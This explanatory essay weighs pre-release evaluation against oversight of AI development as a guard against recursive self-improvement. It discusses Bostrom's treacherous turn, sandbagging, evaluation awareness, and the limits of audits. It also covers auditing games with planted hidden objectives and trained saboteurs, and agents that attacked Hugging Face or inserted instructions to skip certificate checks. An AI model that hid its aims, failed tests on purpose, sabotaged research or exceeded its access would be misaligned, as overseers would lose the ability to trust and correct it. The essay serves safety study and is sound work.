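# Overseeing AI development versus evaluating the finished system as a safeguard against rapid self-improvement

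## How a takeoff could begin before a system is released

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. If AI systems did much of the work of improving AI, capability could rise very fast for a time, a period researchers call a takeoff. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, when machines could not yet help design their successors. AI companies now give a growing share of their development work to AI systems, and company policies and draft laws now address how to guard against a takeoff.

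Finished-system evaluation means examining a trained model shortly before release to decide whether the developer may release it. Process oversight means supervising a developer while it researches, trains, tests and internally uses a system. The developer's own staff, outsiders or a government can do the supervising. The timing of a safeguard matters because a model can start to help with its successor as soon as it works, which may be months before any customer sees it.

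### The self-improvement loop

AI development is largely a cycle of ideas and tests. Researchers think of changes to the training data or the algorithm that might help, write the code, test the changes on a small model, and build the ones that work into the next large model. A language model can do parts of this work, such as writing the code, running the experiments, summarising the results, and producing or grading the practice problems used to train the next model. If the next model does those jobs better, the following cycle goes faster or makes more progress.

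*When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came to use AI in its own development work. Until 2023, its staff wrote code as people at any technology company did. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, which are models that act through software tools, to edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Self-improvement would be fully automated if agents designed and trained a successor by themselves. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

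Most published research also stops short of a closed loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers partly by who checks that an improvement is real. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a scoring model, selects improvements, while people audit the results and decide what to use. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that outsiders know the practice inside leading companies only through what those companies publish, so the survey has the least information about the most advanced work.

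A loop can also change the way it chooses its own improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides one turn of the loop into four steps: diagnosing a weakness, proposing changes, evaluating them and applying the accepted ones. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that also revise the mechanism behind those steps. Once a system does that, an earlier safety check may no longer hold for later versions.

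Roesner and Kohno experimented on a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. The benchmark contained tasks with self-signed security certificates, which software should normally distrust. The rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. An examiner with the right test could have caught the insecure code in the last version, but finding the cause would have required looking at a benchmark from several versions earlier.

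### The stages of development, and where each safeguard acts

Developers do not all work in the same order, and the stages overlap, but most large models go through something like the following.

| Stage | What the developer does | Finished-system evaluation | Process oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Tries out algorithms and data on small models | Does not reach it | Reaches it |
| Pre-training | Trains a large network to predict text from an enormous collection | Does not reach it | Reaches it |
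| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Scores the model's attempts at tasks and strengthens high-scoring behaviour | Does not reach it | Reaches it |
| Checkpoints | Saves copies of the model at moments during training | Only if examiners receive the older copies | Reaches them |
| Testing | Measures abilities and looks for dangerous behaviour | Covers the last tests before release | Covers tests at any point |
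| Internal deployment | Uses the model in-house, including for AI research, before or without release | Does not reach it | Reaches it |
| Release | Opens the model to customers or the public | Decides whether it may happen | Can supply evidence for the decision |
| Later modification | Adds training, tools or surrounding software | Only if someone repeats the examination | Only while the supervision continues |

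The last column describes process oversight with full access. Even a supervisor with formal authority does not oversee the RL stage if they aren't allowed to read the training logs.

Internal deployment matters most for a takeoff, because a model that helps its developer with AI research is already part of the self-improvement loop before its release. Such a model can also do harm at this stage, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026.

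A company or government can use both safeguards. Process oversight can work without tests, for example by requiring human approval for AI-run research, but it can also include tests on a checkpoint or on a model that staff already use. These tests take place earlier than a finished-system evaluation and inform different decisions, such as whether training may continue or whether researchers may use the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a mixture of the two safeguards in November 2026. As Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. Regulators could then block training, internal use or release.

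### A timing example

Suppose a developer finishes a model, uses it internally for three months, and only then submits it to the examination that decides on release. If the developer's AI research output doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, the developer would be producing about 1.7 times as much research (2^(3/4)) when the examination begins as when the model was finished. With a doubling time of one month, it would be producing 8 times as much (2^3).

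This calculation is not a forecast. Both doubling times are assumptions, and the result describes research output rather than capability. Running eight times as many experiments would not necessarily make a model eight times better by any measure.

The three months, at least, are realistic. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, spent the autumn of 2026 studying research inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind the speed-up were unreleased internal models. Three of them, which METR knew by codenames, had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. When METR published, the oldest had therefore gone at least three months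 without a release. A release examination would not cover a model that its developer never releases.

A compulsory wait before internal use would shorten the interval. Amodei promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on the capabilities of future models during the first 14 days after training it. If research output stood still during those 14 days, the factors in the example would fall from 1.7 to about 1.55 and from 8 to about 5.8. For a future law, he proposed a longer initial wait, with an exception for safety work. Diario TI gives its length as 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. Ninety days would take up nearly the whole interval. These figures overstate the effect of waiting, because the developer's older models would continue the research in the meantime.

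In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the 14-day promise and finds it absurdly small. He supposes, optimistically by his own account, that a takeoff would run through six more generations of Claude, in which case the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The blogger thezvi reproduces the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025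 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement, CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, though other causes likely played a large role in late 2025. People were still in charge of the work. Anthropic's staff told the evaluators that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If the pace really has doubled, a safeguard that waits for full automation would have missed it.

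According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but the unreleased models rule this out. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That change is small relative to the confidence interval, which easily includes both numbers, so it is better evidence that the public sees progress late than of any exact rate.

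It is unclear how far to trust the whole estimate, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the material was removed because it was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. One sceptic of takeoff scenarios, quoted in Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), wrote that the report "is missing too much."

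The surviving benchmark evidence is sensitive to method. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and the low end would be a minor change. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR said this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

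Staff estimates are much larger and deserve less weight. The Indian Express reported that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. The estimates came from informal polls on the company's messaging system and from interviews. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

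Lines of code are no better as a measure. Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI cannot speed up, and that the two must advance together. Even instant coding would then at most double their output. Readers worked through this example in response to a post about Anthropic's eightfold figure by Thomas Kwa of METR, who was giving his own views, with which colleagues disagree. An eightfold rise in code exceeds the limit in the example, so either the other work limits output less than the example assumes, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code was. It may just be easier now to try out ideas that lead nowhere.

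### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A takeoff requires each gain to make the next one easier to get, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of discoveries once the easy ones have been made. A research process that runs twice as fast is still a long way from that.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks this could happen soon. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows twice as fast as before while computation grows at its old rate, faster algorithmic progress has to make up the whole difference. If both had contributed equally before, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

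Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes, in a deliberately simple model, that the two matter equally, so that progress varies with the square root of labour if computation for experiments stays on its previous trend. Getting two to three times the progress then requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to roughly ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but those reports are weak evidence, so the match lends her estimate little support. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But in the same model, the need for chips to run experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both slow progress.

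Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, simply extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on research automation. If that trend held, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the most exact statement of what a self-sustaining loop requires. He borrows the logic of epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one other, and defines a reproduction number for AI research:

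R = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is the amount by which a gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit that remains after review, experiments and integration into the next model. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With invented values of *a* = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 1, R is 1.5, so gains would grow. If human reviewers could handle only half as much of the AI's work, χ would fall to 0.25 and R to 0.75, even with the same model in use. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold from economic elasticities.

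In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or more staff make progress faster without changing R, so neither a steep benchmark curve nor METR's factor of two can establish that a loop feeds itself. A loop that has just passed R = 1 can also look like ordinary progress for some time. The length of the development cycle then limits how fast gains can grow. At R = 2, a small gain can double at most once per cycle, however much computation the developer buys. A takeoff can also end, because σ may rise as a line of research runs out and bring R back under 1.

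Burtsev's model is theoretical, and he presents his scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. If it is roughly right, it favours process oversight, because a test of a finished model measures the model's abilities, whereas χ and the cycle length are properties of the organisation around it and can only be estimated by observing the developer at work. Observing one developer may not be enough. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own research and a further 0.5 from what they learn from the other, each would look damped when assessed alone, but their combined reproduction number would be 1.1, ignoring delays.

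There are good reasons to doubt that such a takeoff is close. Chen and colleagues found self-improvement strongest where a dependable outside check exists, as in mathematics and code, and weak where a system has to judge itself. Models that train on their own output can degrade, and computing power is finite. People still choose which research problems matter, and no test suite can score that choice. METR, however, saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, though its evaluators had changed their view of the bottlenecks several times as they learned more and were not confident in it. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear a takeoff expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

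Anthropic has had to judge whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, because its safety policy includes a threshold for this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's test results, is dated one day before the filing. There Anthropic wrote that it did not consider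 this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner says the two statements are compatible, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Someone who had read only the system card would have believed that the threshold had not yet been met.

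## Bostrom's objection to testing a system in isolation

An examination at release may come too late, and even a well-timed one can produce the wrong result. The usual proposal for a potentially dangerous system is to test it in isolation. Its developers keep it in a sealed environment, called a box or sandbox, and run many trials that simulate real situations. If the system behaves well in all of them, they release it.

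### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, objected to this proposal in his book *Superintelligence*. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), presents his objection as a story. Automated cars and weapons spread, and some cause accidents. Smarter versions cause fewer, so people conclude from years of data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a general system that can improve itself and test it in a sandbox, where its behaviour becomes more reassuring as they raise its intelligence. After some adjustments the results are as good as they could be, so the researchers release the system, and disaster follows.

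Nobody in Bostrom's story is careless. The researchers monitor their system during development as well as at the end, and the people who predicted harm have been wrong for decades.

Bostrom argues that behaving well while it is tested in isolation is useful to a system whatever its aims are, because its developers would switch it off or alter it if it misbehaved. A system with harmful aims would therefore cooperate while it is weak, then act on those aims without warning once it is strong enough, a change Bostrom named the treacherous turn. It would reveal itself only when, in his words, "it no longer matters whether we find out". *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that an agent gets more from cooperation and trade than from force, and its operators can shut it down, until it is strong enough to take what it wants and resist them.

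Words such as "pretend" are shorthand here. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns against concluding that a system believes a supervisor is present just because it responds to signs of one. Bostrom's argument requires only that a system behave differently in tests than elsewhere, whatever it believes.

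Bostrom also warned against reading the idea too narrowly. A system might hide some of its abilities and fail the harder tests on purpose. It might even let itself be shut down if its developers were likely to give the next system similar aims. It could malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that engineers studying the failure would trust their next design too much. An examiner would rightly refuse to release the first system, but the danger would pass to its successor.

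In another of Bostrom's examples, the system starts out with no pretence. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, which it does better and better. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Early tests would have found nothing wrong, because the system had not yet thought of the electrodes.

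Some critics find such examples absurd. Richard Loosemore has complained that they rest on a misunderstanding of what it takes to be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at achieving goals. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On that view, a system could understand exactly what its sponsor meant and still do what the goal literally specified.

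### Danaher's criticism

John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, agreed that a system might deceive its testers but thought Bostrom's argument could prove too much. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares the argument to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some suffering appears to serve no greater good. Many atheists infer that it probably serves none, and count this as evidence against a benevolent God. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about God's possible reasons to draw that inference. According to Danaher, Bostrom similarly rejects the inference that an AI is benevolent because it seems so. In both cases, observers cannot follow the plans of a superior mind, so what they see is weak evidence of whether it is benevolent.

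Sceptical theism holds that unknown goods might justify any suffering, which leaves a person who finds an injured child in the woods with no clear reason to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar but smaller problem, limited to beliefs about AI. If a system can hide its abilities, a dangerous one may already exist. In 2015, he wondered whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson was already hiding dangerous abilities. He also compares Bostrom with David Hume, who argued that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. People rightly ignore Hume's argument when they make plans, even though it has merit.

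Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and does not choose between them. The idea may lead to absurd beliefs, in which case Bostrom should revise it and developers should carry on with cautious testing. Or Bostrom may be right about what a superintelligence could do, in which case people should worry even more than he does and stop AI research altogether. Danaher sees one reason to favour the second. Theists believe God made everything, so everything people observe is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas a few trials in an artificial box provide much less evidence for judging an AI.

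His most useful complaint is about the standard of evidence in this debate, where he says a scenario can come to matter greatly in practice merely because it is possible. He does not claim that AI is safe, and he thinks there are legitimate worries about it that his criticism does not answer.

### What ten passed tests are worth

A good answer to the comparison with Hume is that an AI system, unlike the sun, might behave differently when people watch it. One would expect both a safe system and an unsafe one that imitates safety well to pass a safety test. Repeated tests are therefore not independent checks. An unsafe system that passes one test is more likely to pass the next, because the first pass suggests that it is an imitator.

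Suppose that examiners start with a probability of 0.7 that a system is safe, 0.2 that it is unsafe in a way their tests can detect, and 0.1 that it is unsafe and imitates safety. Safe systems and imitators pass every test. A detectable system passes half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of safety after *n* passes and no failures:

P(safe) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5^*n* + 0.1)

| Tests passed | Safe | Unsafe and detectable | Unsafe and imitating safety |
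|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.030 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.0002 | 0.125 |

Ten passes almost rule out a detectable fault and raise the probability of safety to about 0.875. Further passes cannot raise it above that figure, because a safe system and an imitator both pass every time, so the odds between them stay at 7 to 1. The probability of an imitator has also risen slightly, since the tests have almost ruled out the other unsafe systems.

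Treating the tests as independent is an easy mistake, and it understates the risk. In this example, an unsafe system chosen at random has a two-in-three chance of passing a single test. Raising that figure to the tenth power would put its chance of passing all ten tests at under 2 per cent, and the probability that a system that passed them is safe at about 0.993. The risk that such a system is unsafe would then appear to be less than one in a hundred, when it is actually one in eight.

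The calculation partly supports Danaher, because good behaviour in tests is evidence of good aims. But passing more tests can raise the probability of safety only up to a limit, which depends on how probable an imitator was to begin with. If that probability had been 0.001 and the probability of safety 0.799, enough passes would have raised the probability of safety to nearly 0.999. Danaher's question about standards of evidence then becomes the more practical question of how likely a particular training method is to produce an imitator. He allows that a probability of 0.05 or 0.1 may be enough to take an existential risk seriously, so a remaining probability of 0.125 would still be a reason to act.

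There is little evidence about that probability. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn by reinforcement learning in simple environments where the reward favoured one. None emerged on its own, though the evaluators could easily produce similar behaviour by poisoning the data or having the agent copy examples. This counts slightly against the view that an incentive to deceive is enough to produce deception, but simple environments are a poor guide to large language models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that current systems already have the necessary ingredients because they can deceive, understand their circumstances and plan. Other researchers have deliberately trained language models with hidden aims to test whether auditors could find them. Their work shows that developers can build such models, but not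 how often hidden aims arise by accident.

The example also assumes perfect imitation. If an imitator failed 1 per cent of tests, independently of each other, the probability of safety would be about 0.885 after ten passes and 0.95 after a hundred. Long and varied testing is therefore more useful against an imperfect imitator than the table suggests. A hundred near-copies of one test would not help much, since an imitator that passed the first would probably pass the rest.

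### Whether supervising development helps

To get past the ceiling, examiners need evidence that looks different for a safe system and an imitator. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* says it is hard to imagine a purely behavioural test that a truly advanced system could not defeat by pretending. Suppose instead that examiners have a method that never flags a safe system and catches half of all imitators. One clean result after the ten passed tests would raise the probability of safety from 0.875 to 0.933, higher than any number of further passes on the original tests could raise it. The new method would have a ceiling too. If a fifth of imitators could always evade it, no number of repetitions would raise the probability above about 0.972.

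Process oversight can supply such evidence in several ways. One is to observe a system before it is able to pretend. Bostrom allows for a brief moment, which he calls the "conception of deception", before a system has worked out that it needs to hide something. Danaher describes this as the only hope in Bostrom's account, and a small one, because Bostrom expects the system to conceal the evidence quickly. An examination at release would normally miss this moment, but an overseer with saved checkpoints could go back and look for it. A later version of the model cannot change earlier checkpoints if it has no access to where the developer stores them. If test behaviour changed sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, the overseer could investigate what happened in training between them.

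Early observation is less helpful against the system that wanted to please its sponsor. That system was sincerely pleasant while it was weak, so a checkpoint from that time would contain no deception. The researchers in Bostrom's scenario watched their system at every level of intelligence, and what they saw made them more confident. Supervising all of development would not have saved them if they supervised only behaviour.

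An overseer would have a better chance of finding the problem by reading the training data, the rules by which the developer scores the model's attempts, and the records of what people changed and why. Someone who read the instruction to make the sponsor happy could have seen that it permitted too much, perhaps long before the system did. Developers of today's models do not write down one final goal, but they do write scoring rules, which can also permit too much.

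Bostrom expected secret monitoring of a system's internal workings to fail as well, because a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that someone might be watching and adjust its thinking. He may be right, but it seems hard for a system to use a plan while hiding it from people who can read its internal workings, especially if it has only just become capable of forming one. The training data and scoring rules are safer evidence because the system under examination did not write them. They are less safe where earlier models wrote or graded the practice problems, because the overseer then has to trust those models too.

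Process oversight also reveals how a system came to pass its tests. Bostrom's researchers got their excellent results "after some further adjustments". Suppose developers repair and retest every system that fails until it passes. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a repair makes the system safe half the time and otherwise turns it into an imitator. The 0.2 probability of a detectable system then splits evenly, leaving a probability of 0.8 that a system is safe and 0.2 that it imitates safety. An examiner who saw only the last ten passes, and assumed there had been no earlier tests, would report a 0.875 probability that the system is safe. For a system that had failed and been repaired, the correct figure would be 0.5. The examiner could learn from the developer's records which case applied.

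None of this helps if the overseers only run the release tests earlier and more often. A system that began to pretend before the first test would pass at every checkpoint, and the ceiling would stay at 0.875. The same is true if the pretence begins between checkpoints and the overseers look only at test results. Adding overseers does not help either if they all rely on one method.

A system may also behave well in tests without any plan to misbehave later, and then change through further learning. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* treats this as a possible form of "changing its mind". No examination before release could catch such a change, and only oversight that continued through the later learning could observe it as it happened.

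### Drexler's overseen research process

Bostrom's story concerns one system that improves itself and has lasting aims of its own. K. Eric Drexler, his colleague at Oxford, doubted that a takeoff needed such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler describes self-improvement as a property of the research process. In his account, AI systems carry out limited tasks, which he calls services, such as proposing an algorithm, training a model or testing a component. The results improve the tools for the next round of research, so the technology as a whole improves faster and faster. No component is tasked with improving itself or steering the world towards a goal, and selection for efficiency works against components that spend effort on anything except their task. If research worked this way, no single system would need an aim that it had reason to hide.

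Drexler then asks whether people would slow such a process down. His answer depends on what they do in it:

- Participation means acting inside the research loop, for example by writing code or approving each experiment. It can delay the work.
- Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. It directs the loop from outside.
- Monitoring means watching information flows, the use of resources and the abilities of new components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. It too operates from outside.

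He argues that developers could therefore automate participation and keep guidance and monitoring without slowing basic research. A later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives an example of harmless automation. Researchers once worked out gradients, the calculations that tell a network how to adjust itself, by hand for each family of models. Software such as Theano took over this laborious and error-prone job, and nobody lost control of AI as a result.

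Monitoring avoids disrupting research only as long as it finds nothing, because an intervention stops or redirects the work. It also has to keep up with the research. Suppose one cycle of research takes a day and a proper review of its results takes three. If the next cycle must wait for the review, each cycle takes four days. If the review runs alongside the research, three more cycles will have built on a faulty result by the time the reviewers find the fault. If the research ran eight times as fast, twenty-four more cycles would have built on it. The limits of human review therefore matter even when people are outside the research loop, unless AI does some of the reviewing.

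Drexler proposes that AI systems criticise and monitor one another, and he thinks that deceptive collusion among them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. This is more plausible if the systems are really different. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), which revisits his "comprehensive AI services" more than four years later, finds that he neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks, and gave the general impression that each job would have a separate model trained from scratch. A comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* adds that systems such as ChatGPT turned out more unified than his writing had led people to expect. If copies of one model write the code, run the tests and review the results, a fault in that model may affect all three, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single review.

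Drexler also assumed that basic research need not act directly on the outside world, so he placed most of the danger in applications. OpenAI's agents provided a counterexample when they attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Overseers therefore have to monitor what research systems do as well as what they produce, though the attack does not refute Drexler's distinction between participation and monitoring.

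The other difficulty is competition. In his *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander imagines a service that studies past methods of making paperclips and suggests plans to a human, who then makes paperclips 10 per cent more effectively. An agent that pursued the goal itself might do far better, so Alexander expects pressure to build one eventually. He writes that Drexler disagrees, but that he does not understand Drexler's reasons.

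Drexler replies that competition pushes people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as missile guidance or financial trading, but not strategic ones. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and that leaders like to keep their authority. This reasonably explains why a chief executive would still choose the company's research goals. It is a much weaker explanation of why anyone would check the work, because checking takes time and staff whoever holds the authority. Drexler suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". A person would still be making the decision, but this would provide hardly any human oversight.

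Later events partly support each side. Alexander's summary of the report treated automating every part of AI research as an odd project that would be nobody's first choice. Anthropic has since moved some way towards it because delegation speeds up the work, though people there still direct the research, as Drexler predicted. But in his 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described a path to faster progress on which "eventually, fewer and fewer human insights" would be necessary. A company that follows this path has a commercial reason to remove people from the research loop and no similar reason to pay for monitors outside the loop.

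## An audit with and without access to training data

Bostrom could only imagine how a test might fail, but researchers can now measure how often examiners find a fault deliberately put into a model. In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden aim or habit, and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know the answer, they can count the examiners' mistakes, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

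### The hidden-objective audit

Much of this work follows a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues organised in 2025. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a developer scores answers, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams examined the model blind. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective.

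For process oversight, the relevant comparison is between examiners who can read the training data and examiners who have only the model. The brief account by Sheshadri and colleagues does not report results separately for the two groups, and four teams would be too few to settle the question anyway. The result most favourable to training data would be that only one team lacked it and only that team failed. Even if the data made no difference and one team was going to fail regardless, that team would be the one to fail one time in four. Three successes out of four are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere between 19 and 99 per cent, so even the overall success rate is very uncertain.

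There is still good reason to expect training records to help, because they may suggest questions that an examiner with only the model would have to think of unaided. Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right question was a large part of the difficulty. They used two methods to plant each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, and two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

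The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by talking to the model, and tools for inspecting the network's internals did not help. The agent then received a tool that makes a model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training examples had contained such users. With this hint, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool had in effect recovered part of the training data from the finished model, which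 an examiner with access to that data would not have needed to do.

The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, the average was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A clean audit is therefore better evidence about some models than about others, and an examiner who does not know how a model was trained cannot tell which case applies.

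Tools that read a network's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. When the agent audited a model that cheated at impossible programming tasks, one such tool picked up activity related to programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

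All these models make training data look more useful than it may be in practice. To plant a behaviour through example conversations, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 that displayed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, so anyone who read ten at random would almost certainly have seen it. If only one example in 100,000 displayed a fault, a person who read a thousand would miss it 99 per cent of the time. A fault could also arise without any example of it in the data, because many slightly flawed scoring rules reward the same bad habit. Marks and colleagues used only one model, and its objective was planted on purpose, so their study cannot show how well auditors would find a fault like that.

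### The overt-saboteur audit

The strongest recent result in favour of examining a finished system comes from Anthropic. The company's existing models help build and assess new ones, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successor less safe. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model would detect such a saboteur.

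The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extensive knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. They instructed it to sabotage the tasks it did for the company and recorded its responses. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from these records and trained new models on the rest. This produced three models that carried out sabotage, one of which was also trained on invented documents that gave a motive for it. Two harmless models served as controls.

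An automated auditor then ran with the same settings as in a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the corresponding job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do one time in 32. He put the probability that a model was sabotaging the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

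On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. For example, if a model did something blatant in one transcript out of 200, a batch of 2,100 would contain about ten examples, and a batch with none would be extremely unlikely if the transcripts were independent. But ten bad transcripts hardly change an average over 2,100, especially if the rest contain a lot of erratic behaviour, as they did here even for the harmless models. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated scores would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use.

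The audit's main limit is that its saboteurs were overt, as the paper's title says. Nobody trained them to evade an audit. Two had learned from a model instructed to be subtle, but even they sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. In the terms of the earlier example with ten passed tests, all three were unsafe and detectable, so the audit provides little evidence about a system that imitates safety. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that just works slightly worse than it could to be far harder to catch, because each poor result would look like an ordinary error. Auditors might have to compare average performance over many tasks, which their automated tools do not yet do well. A model might also behave well because it recognises the audit. One saboteur already considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was real or a test.

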